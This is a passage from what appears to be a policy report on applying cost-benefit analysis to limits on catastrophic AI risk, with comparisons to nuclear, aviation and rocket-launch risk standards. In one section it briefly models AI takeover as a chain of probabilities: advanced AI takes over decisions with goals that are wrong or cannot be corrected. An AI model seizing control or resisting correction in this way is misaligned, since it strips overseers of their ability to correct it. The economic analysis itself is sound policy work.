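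The clearest advocates of the precautionary principle are in international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle already obliges governments to act against the possibility of human extinction from AI, as part of their duty to protect the right to life. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but argue that this cannot excuse delay because the harm would be so large and permanent.

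Critics reply that officials cannot avoid relying on probabilities. Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking", because a policymaker has to choose something, even if the choice is to do nothing. An official who declined to estimate the baseline risk but rejected Option A would be acting as though that risk were below 6 in 10,000, the level at which the cap's benefits equal its costs. The α method is open to the same criticism. In the example, a 5 percent weight on the worst case has the same effect as a 5 percent probability that the worst case is true.

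That argument shows that every decision implies a probability, but the probability may be poorly supported. Two officials may both act as though the baseline were 5 in 10,000, one after studying a century of accident records and the other after guessing. It is useful for the public to know whether an official's estimate rests on evidence or a guess. Still, the criticism removes one reason for preferring the α method, since an agency cannot use the method to avoid defending its view of how likely the worst case is.

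A more damaging objection is that either side can invent the worst case. The weight that Option A needs falls from 5 percent to half a percent if supporters of the cap raise the dangerous end of the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and rises to 56 percent if opponents lower it to 1 in 1,000. Opponents can also imagine a disaster that the cap would cause. Without the most capable AI, scientists might fail to stop a natural pandemic, or a hostile country might gain a decisive military lead. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about research on dangerous pathogens, which might prevent the next pandemic or start it. A principle that forbids any action with a catastrophic worst case would forbid both the research and a ban on it.

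Precaution can also cause deaths. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious hidden defect. Maximin would keep the drug off the market, and thousands of patients would die without it. An AI cap could similarly cause deaths by slowing medical research. Option A's net benefit of $4 billion a year equals the value of 400 lives, so 400 additional deaths a year would reduce it to zero. Neither the people who died nor the officials who imposed the cap would know that it was responsible.

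Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, takes these objections seriously but does not reject maximin altogether. In a 2020 article, *Maximin*, he called it generally a terrible idea for regulation, but described four situations in which it can be attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a tiny probability matters. In the other two, the risk has fat tails or regulators cannot assign probabilities. He warned that maximin becomes hard to defend in these last two situations if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. He also asked regulators to consider "miracles", the unlikely but enormous benefits that a new technology might bring.

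AI fits the last two of Sunstein's situations, and the warning also applies to it. His test would therefore support a cap that costs $5 billion a year and leaves most uses of AI alone, but not one that stops development altogether.

Supporters of a cap have one good reply to the claim that the two sides are symmetrical. The agency can loosen a cap that proves too strict, and the country will recover most of the delayed benefits, but no later rule can bring back a million people. This reply does not apply to patients who die during the delay, and time lost in a race with a foreign rival might also be impossible to recover. The reply is strongest for a cap that the agency reviews often and weakest for one that Congress fixes in statute.

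### Attempts to change the circular

Several authors have tried to add catastrophic risk to Circular A-4. Farber wanted OMB to name methods such as α weighting in the guidance, so that agencies would do more than describe scenarios in words. Agencies could choose their method but would explain which they had used and why. Where possible, they would share standard scenarios, as climate scientists do, so that readers could compare rules.

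Phillips-Robins drafted an amendment that keeps cost-benefit analysis and rejects the precautionary principle. Agencies would estimate costs and benefits even for extreme risks, allow for fat tails, and add a detailed argument in words whenever the result depended on a low probability of an enormous loss. The last requirement makes sense because almost any story about extinction could otherwise justify almost any rule. The law professor and judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, and at that value Option A would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 120,000. Phillips-Robins suggests being more suspicious of more spectacular claims, because a claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely than a modest one to rest on an error.

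He also wanted agencies to stop dismissing risks just because they fall below some arbitrary probability. These two pieces of advice conflict, and under the amendment officials must use their judgement to balance them. This is probably unavoidable, because a fixed cut-off at, say, 1 in 100,000 would make the whole case for a rule depend on whether an estimate fell just above or just below it.

The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI, commented on OMB's 2023 draft. The comment, published as Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed a footnote that encouraged agencies to consider whether a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. LawAI wanted considerably more:

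- a minimum period that every analysis must cover
- a clear statement that very unlikely catastrophes can count among a rule's "important" and "likely" effects
- fuller guidance on conflicting models and irreversible harm
- a discount rate of zero for some irreversible losses
- OIRA review of any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk

The last request would have mattered for small rules, because a low-cost rule can affect a large danger and still fall below the dollar threshold, which was $200 million when the Project commented.

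OMB's reply to the comments lists the Project among those who favoured counting global effects, but its section on uncertainty does not mention the Project's request for more guidance. OMB added the mathematics of certainty equivalents to the final text, as other commenters had asked, but did not adopt the zero discount rate the Project wanted.

OMB had some reason to be cautious. Farber concedes that decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes of unknown probability, and Dudley had urged OMB to keep to widely accepted methods so that the circular would survive changes of president. Most economists accepted certainty equivalents, but they would not have accepted a 5 percent weight on a worst case.

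An agency using any of these methods today would have to justify them under the 2003 Circular A-4, and an opponent would surely cite the 2025 science order to challenge a baseline of 1 in 100. The agency's best defence would be to publish the 5 percent threshold and let readers judge whether the worst case deserves that much weight.

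## What an AI limit costs, and how much economists say it is worth paying

So far, the $5 billion annual cost of Option A has been an assumption. An agency would have to estimate the cost by adding up what developers would spend on safety, what the public would lose if AI's benefits arrived later, and what the country would lose if developers moved abroad. It would then have to show that the reduction in risk is worth the total. Several economists and philosophers have calculated what such a reduction is worth, and most of their answers are far above $5 billion a year.

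### Testing, security, audits and paperwork

To meet the cap, a developer would have to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, guard their weights against theft, pay outside auditors and document the work. An agency counts only the spending that the rule adds to the baseline. If a company already tests every model because its customers expect it, the agency counts neither the cost of those tests nor the safety they provide.

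The few published estimates mostly cover paperwork. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal implied roughly 330 hours a year for each of the 15 companies it might cover. The policy analyst Will Rinehart put the burden at up to 1,140 hours per business, according to From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation. Even at his figure and $200 an hour, 15 companies would spend about $3.4 million a year, less than a thousandth of Option A's cost. The newsletter objects more to the combined effect of dozens of such rules on tens of thousands of companies, which it says would cost billions of dollars and keep start-ups out of the market. That worry is reasonable for broad AI laws, but the Commerce proposal covered only the largest developers.

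According to LawAI, two state bills on catastrophic risk would have been fairly cheap to follow. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, as drafted, required developers to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care against large disasters. Companies could choose the precautions that did least harm to innovation, although SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down. A probability cap would also let a company choose its methods. But while "reasonable care" lets a company stop when the next precaution costs too much, a cap would require it to continue until it met the cap.

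### Delay, departure and what the circular counts

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, a cost is anything that people give up because of the rule, whether or not anyone receives a bill for it. The 1993 order likewise lists harm to productivity and competitiveness among the costs agencies should assess. An AI limit would have effects of several kinds:

| Effect of the limit | Treatment under the 2003 text |
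|---|---|
| Extra testing, security, audits and staff time | Cost |
| Government inspectors | Cost |
| Fines paid to the government | Transfer, which nets to zero |
| AI products that arrive later or never | Cost, equal to the lost value to users and lost profit |
| Sales that start-ups lose to larger rivals | Mostly a transfer, though weaker competition is a cost |
| American earnings lost when developers leave | Cost |
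| Foreign companies' gains | Separate line, outside the main estimate |
| Danger that moves abroad with the developers | Smaller benefit |

The delayed products could easily matter most. If Option A also cost the country $10 billion a year by delaying AI benefits, its $4 billion net benefit would become a $6 billion loss. A modest delay could cost that much. Suppose each year's new models are worth $40 billion a year more to the country than the previous year's. If safety testing held back every release by three months, people would be using last year's models for a quarter of each year, and the country would lose $10 billion.

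With that delay, the event would have to kill about 1.7 million Americans, instead of 1 million, for Option A to break even. Even with HHS's central VSL of $14.1 million, Option A would not break even at 1 million deaths. If OIRA counted the delay under the ten-for-one requirement, the agency would need about $214 billion in offsetting savings, slightly more than the savings the whole government recorded in fiscal 2025.

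An agency could also overstate the loss by counting all of a developer's lost sales. If a developer sells $10 billion less, its customers still have the money and can buy something else, so the country loses only the difference between what the product was worth to them and what it would have cost to supply. A delay also costs much less than a permanent loss. If a stream of AI benefits has a present value of $1 trillion, postponing all of it by a year costs about $29 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $65 billion at 7 percent.

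If developers move abroad, the rule's costs rise and its benefits fall. The table is based on the assumption that some of the risk leaves the country, where nothing reduces it, and that the cap removes 90 percent of the rest.

| Invented figures for Option A, per year | Benefit | Compliance cost | Other losses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example so far | $9 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
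| $10 billion of AI benefits delayed | $9 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | −$6 billion |
| A fifth of the risk moves abroad | $7.2 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $2.2 billion |
| A fifth moves, and Americans lose $3 billion in earnings | $7.2 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion | −$0.8 billion |

Even with no lost earnings, Option A would fail if more than about 44 percent of the risk moved abroad. How many developers would leave depends largely on what the statute covers. A company could escape a cap on work done in the United States by training its models elsewhere, but it could escape a cap on every model sold to Americans only by giving up its American customers, which few would do.

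### McGinnis's case against regulating

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis claims an "overwhelming case" against current rules aimed at existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). He argues that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would hold back useful work without knowing whether they had made anyone safer.

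In the example, a regulator can add to the cost by restricting harmless research or reduce the benefit by overlooking dangerous research. If the agency had only an even chance of restricting the right work, Option A's expected benefit would fall to $4.5 billion, which is less than its compliance cost even without counting the cost of any delay.

LawAI's point about the state bills partly addresses this problem, because regulators don't have to know which research is dangerous if companies choose the precautions. But under a numerical cap, someone still has to estimate each company's risk and compare it with the limit, and regulators may be no better at that than at judging research.

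Another reply is that governments have never waited for exact probabilities. An article in Lawfare makes this argument against the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which called estimates of AI risk too uncertain to guide policy. History supports Lawfare, but it shows only that governments may regulate without good numbers. McGinnis could accept that and still maintain that this regulation would do more harm than good. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh accepted that nobody can specify the probabilities as an insurer would, but thought that giving up cost-benefit analysis would lose a disciplined way to weigh so large a loss.

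McGinnis was also judging regulation as of 2022, when testers had few ways to measure what a model could do. They can now test for some dangerous capabilities directly, such as helping with laboratory work, so a rule can target the model rather than the research behind it. His argument still mostly holds against a rule that restricts whole fields of research.

In a 2010 essay, *Accelerating AI*, he also suggested that the government support research on safe AI instead of restricting the technology. This alternative would be awkward for an agency comparing options under the 1993 order, because funding research doesn't delay products.

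### Early estimates of what safety is worth

Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction well before most economists took an interest. One example was a particle collider on Long Island, which a few people feared might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner multiplied a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million by his minimum estimate of the loss, $600 trillion, to get an expected cost of $60 million a year. That was large enough to affect the case for the collider, even though the danger was almost certainly imaginary.

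The $600 trillion comes to less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time, about a hundredth of the VSL that American agencies use. The expected cost is proportional to the probability, so at 1 in a billion it would be only $0.6 million. Posner had no firm evidence for either number.

Shulman and Thornley use official values in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a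 car crash.

They propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, because at least five-ninths of the world would die in the event.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
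- At $7 million each, the lowest VSL the Department of Transportation used, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even with the least favourable official values, returning about $1.60 of benefit for each dollar of cost. With the department's main VSL of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over $20 per dollar. They also show that the result doesn't depend on counting benefits to future generations. About 80 percent of the American years of life saved would belong to people alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

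The case for the package depends on it reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To support that figure, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be true, but the thought experiment only restates their judgement and gives no evidence for it. On the cautious values, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the margin is thin.

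Of the total, about $122 billion would go to a national network that looks for new germs in waterways and wastewater, and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if parts of it would fail on their own. Shulman and Thornley make a good case that a repeat of Covid-19 would be costly enough to justify the pandemic measures without any appeal to unprecedented disasters, but there has been no comparable AI disaster to support the same argument for AI spending.

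### How much of national income to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output to deal with a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones, a Stanford economist, uses the pandemic response to show that people will pay a lot to avoid dying, but he does not claim that the response was the right size.

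In his model, people face a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and can spend money beforehand to lower it. If X is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

Risk = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × (1 − ξ)^X

Jones sets δ0, the risk with no spending, at 1 percent. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk (φ = 0.5) and that one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part (ξ = 0.5). He values a life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

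| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| Twenty years to prepare instead of ten | 10.2 percent |
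| One future generation counts | 29.5 percent |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, over $2 trillion a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

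The baseline result looks much too high when converted into dollars. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth $33,000. The cause appears to be that the formula counts a decade of sacrifice as a single year. Jones measures the value of life in years of income but compares it with the sacrifice in one period, which lasts ten years.

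If an agency counted all ten years, the first dollar of spending in Jones's baseline would buy about 41 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero. At a 5 percent risk, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth, and very large spending would again pass a cost-benefit test. Jones's conclusion may still be right, but only if the risk is higher or safety is cheaper than he assumes.

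### Trading growth against extinction

An earlier Jones paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how long a society should go on using an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by g a year and brings a yearly chance δ of extinction. People should continue only while:

Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < g ÷ δ

With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on η from the Ramsey formula. If η is 1, the left-hand side reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and the chance that AI has killed everyone is about a third. If η is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with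 a total risk of about 4 percent. OMB uses an η of 1.4, which is between these two values.

Jones also found that people might reasonably accept large risks if AI cured diseases and lengthened lives, because lives would then be at stake either way. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing the economy without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people who wait still get richer and may later get the AI at a lower risk. For an agency, the distinction is whether a limit would delay AI's benefits or eliminate them.

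Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a similar choice. The "p(doom)" of the title is researchers' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, and they break it into steps: advanced AI arrives (p1), it takes over major decisions (p2), and its goals are wrong from the start (p3) or go wrong later and cannot be corrected (p4). Then:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

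Setting every step at one half gives 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner do not commit to an estimate. They calculate how large a risk an ideal planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, assuming growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and up to 40 percent with a successful one. In their main case, where growth is 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, η is 1.5 and any extinction is immediate, the planner accepts a risk of no more than 0.28 percent.

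They stress that this answer is extremely sensitive to η. It also depends on how they value life. They treat death as equal to living at a subsistence level. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level reproduces their figures, but it would mean that a person can live on little more than a dollar a year. When η is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth over 400 times a year's consumption, compared with about 11 times in HHS's figure. The last column shows their results recalculated with the HHS ratio.

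| η | Largest acceptable risk, as published | With HHS's value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 45 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | About 10 percent |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | About 5 percent |

An agency that adopted the 0.28 percent figure would therefore be using a value of life about 40 times the official one. With the official value, the planner accepts much more risk, but only because the model assumes 30 percent growth, which no economy has ever sustained.

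Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. With η at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30 percent a year would recover from such a cut in about seven years. Even when both p3 and p4 are only 1 percent, the planner would give up at least 10 percent. They contrast this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". However, no one can buy complete certainty, and they do not estimate how much risk a given sum would remove.

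### Several catastrophes at once

A government that accepted these results for AI would face similar claims about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that the government cannot judge each claim separately and add up the answers. Averting all of the catastrophes may be wrong even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

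An invented example in the spirit of their model shows why. A country faces four possible catastrophes. It would give up as much as 25 percent of its consumption permanently to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 20 percent of whatever consumption remains. Taken alone, each is worth averting. If η is 2, the overall effect of averting n of them is equivalent to multiplying consumption by:

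(1 + n ÷ 3) × 0.8^n

Averting one or two catastrophes is like a 7 percent rise in consumption, and averting three is like a 2 percent rise. Averting all four is like a 4 percent fall, so the country would be better off doing nothing than averting all of them. Before it pays for the fourth, it has already given up almost half its consumption, so a further sacrifice hurts much more than the first one did.

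This hardly affects Option A, which costs about 0.02 percent of GDP, but it matters a great deal for any proposal to spend 8 percent of GDP on AI alone.

A simpler kind of overlap could affect a small rule. Suppose that compulsory screening of DNA orders would halve the 1 in 1,000 chance of the event, a benefit worth $5 billion a year, and that Option A alone is worth $9 billion. The two benefits add up to $14 billion, although removing the entire risk is worth only $10 billion. Once screening is in place, Option A saves 400 expected lives instead of 900, and its $4 billion benefit no longer covers its cost, so the order in which agencies act could decide which rule passes.

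### What an agency would have to prove

Most of these calculations depend on how much risk a dollar removes, and assumptions about that vary widely. Option A removes 0.09 percentage points of risk for $5 billion, or about $56 billion per point. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $4 trillion per point. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes a quarter of a point, at a cost of more than $100 trillion per point. If the event would kill every American, removing one point is worth $34 trillion at a $10 million VSL. The benefits would therefore far exceed the costs at Shulman and Thornley's figure and fall far short of them at Jones's.

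Neither price is based on observation. Jones chose a middle value for effectiveness, from a range that runs from useless to almost perfectly effective. An agency could not do that in a final rule. It would also have to defend using the VSL for such large risks, and the starting probability, which the economists mostly take from surveys and published guesses.

The economists also leave out much of what a regulator has to count. In Jones's model, a planner buys safety with money and there are no side effects, whereas a cap can delay products and drive developers abroad. The planner also has no rivals. If a foreign industry creates part of the risk, American spending removes less of it than the models imply, and the country may need an agreement with other governments to make the spending worthwhile. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1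 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

These differences tend to favour paying for research over imposing a limit. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, the $10 billion they allow for AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. An agency analysing Option A could include research funding among its alternatives and might well find that it had the highest net benefits. But Congress would have to provide the money, and research alone would not require developers to use the findings.

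## Federal rules that already fix a tolerable chance of disaster

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, rockets and chemical plants have used numerical risk limits for decades. They took their main numbers from accident records, everyday risks or another agency's practice, not from a comparison of net benefits like the one between Options A and B. They usually applied cost-benefit analysis afterwards, to decide how much further to reduce the risk.

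### Nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health but does not define it. For two decades, regulators judged a plant safe if its design could withstand a set of assumed accidents, without estimating how likely a worse one was. The first full estimate of that likelihood appeared in 1975. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted plants to be.

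In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress created in 1957, drafted numerical limits on risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history from 2025, describes the draft. For each kind of risk, the committee proposed a limit that no plant could exceed and a stricter goal. It based the cancer figures on a comparison with coal. Generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours from coal, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year, was thought to kill 10 to 200 people through pollution, so the committee set the nuclear limit at 10 deaths and the goal at two. Plants would also have to make any further improvement that cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death avoided.

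The committee wanted deaths in large accidents to count for more than the same number of deaths in small ones, and proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is an exponent, as that purpose suggests, 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about 4,000, and a million deaths count as about 16 million. In the example, this would make moving from Option A to Option B worth about $14 billion a year, far more than its $4 billion cost.

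The NRC's 1986 safety goals contain no such weighting. Under them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the cancer death risk of people within ten miles. Later industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications, converts these limits to yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The NRC thought 0.1 percent was low enough that neighbours would have no special concern about the plant, but it did not claim that a higher figure would be dangerous. Many industry commenters had preferred 1 percent.

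Both goals limit the risk to individuals, and neither limits the total number of deaths. The same percentages apply to a reactor beside a city and one in a desert, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. An AI rule copied from these goals would therefore not directly cap the chance of a million deaths.

The better-known benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage is less binding than many accounts suggest. The NRC tried it out in 1983, left it out of the 1986 policy and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The commissioners said in the same decision that uncertainties were still too great to make such figures licensing requirements. Behrens and Özcan, whose comparison of industries supplied the figures in the first section, say that operators must demonstrate these levels, but the official history contradicts this.

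NRC staff spent several years trying to define a "large release" for the benchmark of 1 in 1,000,000 for a large radioactive release. They gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the benchmark far stricter than the health goals. For changes to existing plants, the NRC now uses 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. Plants above that level should propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it unchanged.

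Operators estimate these frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and operators then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10. This sequence would lead to core damage about once in 100,000 years. Analysts base the failure probabilities on records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of.

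### The cost test for reactor upgrades

The NRC uses cost-benefit analysis when it wants a licensed plant to add or change something, which it calls a backfit. Under *Backfitting*, a rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that this increase justifies the cost. If adequate protection requires the change, the agency must impose it without that test and may consider cost only when choosing between ways of reaching the required level.

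This division resulted from a lawsuit. The NRC's 1985 version of the rule allowed the agency to consider economic costs in decisions where the statute did not permit it, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in August 1987 (ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1987). The NRC issued a corrected rule the next year.

Because the test requires a substantial increase in safety, an upgrade whose benefits slightly exceed its costs can still fail. NRC staff treat a reduction in core-damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 a year as clearly substantial, and also consider how well the containment building would hold. In 1983 the agency told staff to stop doing cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the numerical objectives, which in effect treated that plant as safe enough.

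To value an upgrade, the NRC puts a price on radiation dose. A person-rem is one rem of dose to one person, so 1,000 people who each receive a tenth of a rem receive 100 person-rem together. The 1983 trial value was $1,000 per person-rem, which staff later treated as covering property damage outside the plant as well. The agency now calculates the price from the value of a statistical life:

Price per person-rem = VSL × risk of fatal cancer per rem

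With a VSL of $9 million and a risk of about 6 in 10,000 per rem, the price is a little over $5,000 per person-rem. An accident that delivered 2 million person-rem would therefore cost about $10 billion from the dose alone. An upgrade that cut the accident's yearly probability by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $1 million a year, plus any property damage avoided.

How much cost matters often depends on whether a measure is needed for adequate protection, and the NRC has no numerical threshold for that. In 1990 the commissioners declined to write a general definition and said they would judge each plant case by case. The orders that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan show how much discretion this leaves the agency. According to an NRC list of those orders, the agency required reliable vents in certain reactors to ensure adequate protection, so no cost test applied. It justified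 the later order, for vents that would also work during a severe accident, as an improvement worth its cost, using figures and a qualitative argument for having several layers of defence.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. It also pressed the agency to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety and to reconsider its radiation standards (POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). By early September 2026, the NRC had proposed nearly all the rules in the rewrite (Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). The chairman, Ho Nieh, aimed to finalize the main reactor-licensing proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor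 Licensing Overhaul*). In mid-July 2026, the backfit rule still had its cost test and its exception for adequate protection.

Radiation law currently combines a maximum dose, 100 millirem a year for members of the public, with a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC has proposed keeping the maximum but replacing ALARA with a list of actions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, an AP report, quotes a nuclear consultant who calls ALARA a "moving target" for regulation. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

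Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)). The NRC's own science lends support to his position. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency kept the model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and found no evidence for a threshold below which radiation is safe. If every millirem carries some risk, cheap reductions below the limit still save lives. At $5,000 per person-rem, cutting the dose of 1,000 people from 100 to 50 millirem is worth $250,000 a year.

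An AI cap would raise the same question. The example assumes that companies reduce the risk exactly to the cap. A duty to take any additional precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents would sometimes lower the risk further, but companies would complain, as the nuclear industry does, that they could never be sure they had done enough.

Part 53, a licensing route that the NRC finalised in March 2026, gives applicants more control over how risk is measured and limited. They propose their own risk measures and performance objectives and show how their designs meet them (Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*). Another NRC rule, due to take effect in February 2027 barring significant objections, would narrow the work of the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals. The committee would lose its authority to recommend a rulemaking and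 get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

### Aircraft and rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems, typically one that destroys the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The regulation itself doesn't include that number, and manufacturers can propose another way to comply, but in practice they design to meet it.

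Engineers derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours. The engineers made a round guess that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share of that rate. They wanted new aircraft to be no more dangerous than the ones already flying, so they did not have to put a dollar value on a life.

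A cost-benefit analyst would have set the limit by comparing the value of each reduction in risk with its cost. For a failure that would kill all 150 people on an aircraft, cutting the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per hour is worth about $19 per flight hour, using the Transportation Department's $14.2 million value of a statistical life. Another tenfold reduction is worth about $1.90. The resulting limit would be stricter for larger aircraft.

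Manufacturers estimate an aircraft's risk by combining the measured failure rates of its parts, much as nuclear analysts do, because testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Regulators also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Software does not wear out, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate the probability of a design error in it, so regulators expect more rigorous development and checking when an error would have more serious consequences.

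In August 2024 the FAA revised the rule to define an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type, but left the one-in-a-billion figure in guidance. It also tightened the rules on hidden failures, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails too. Many manufacturers already followed similar European requirements, which limited the extra cost. Because the economic analysis used existing practice as its baseline, the FAA had little reason to examine whether one in a billion was the right number.

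The FAA allows a commercial rocket launch only if the expected number of deaths and serious injuries across the whole public is no more than 0.0001 and no individual's risk exceeds 1 in a million. To estimate these risks, the operator simulates possible failures, maps where debris would fall and counts the people there. For a new rocket with no flight record, the operator must use the record of comparable new rockets, many of which failed early.

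The first version of this limit came from the Air Force's launch ranges. It allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each type of hazard, such as debris or toxic gas. In 2016 the FAA replaced it with the current limit on all hazards combined, partly because the old one had forced it to process waivers. Cost did influence the number in this case, but as a reason to revise an inherited standard. An executive order of August 2025 directed the Transportation Department to reconsider the launch rules and possibly amend or rescind them.

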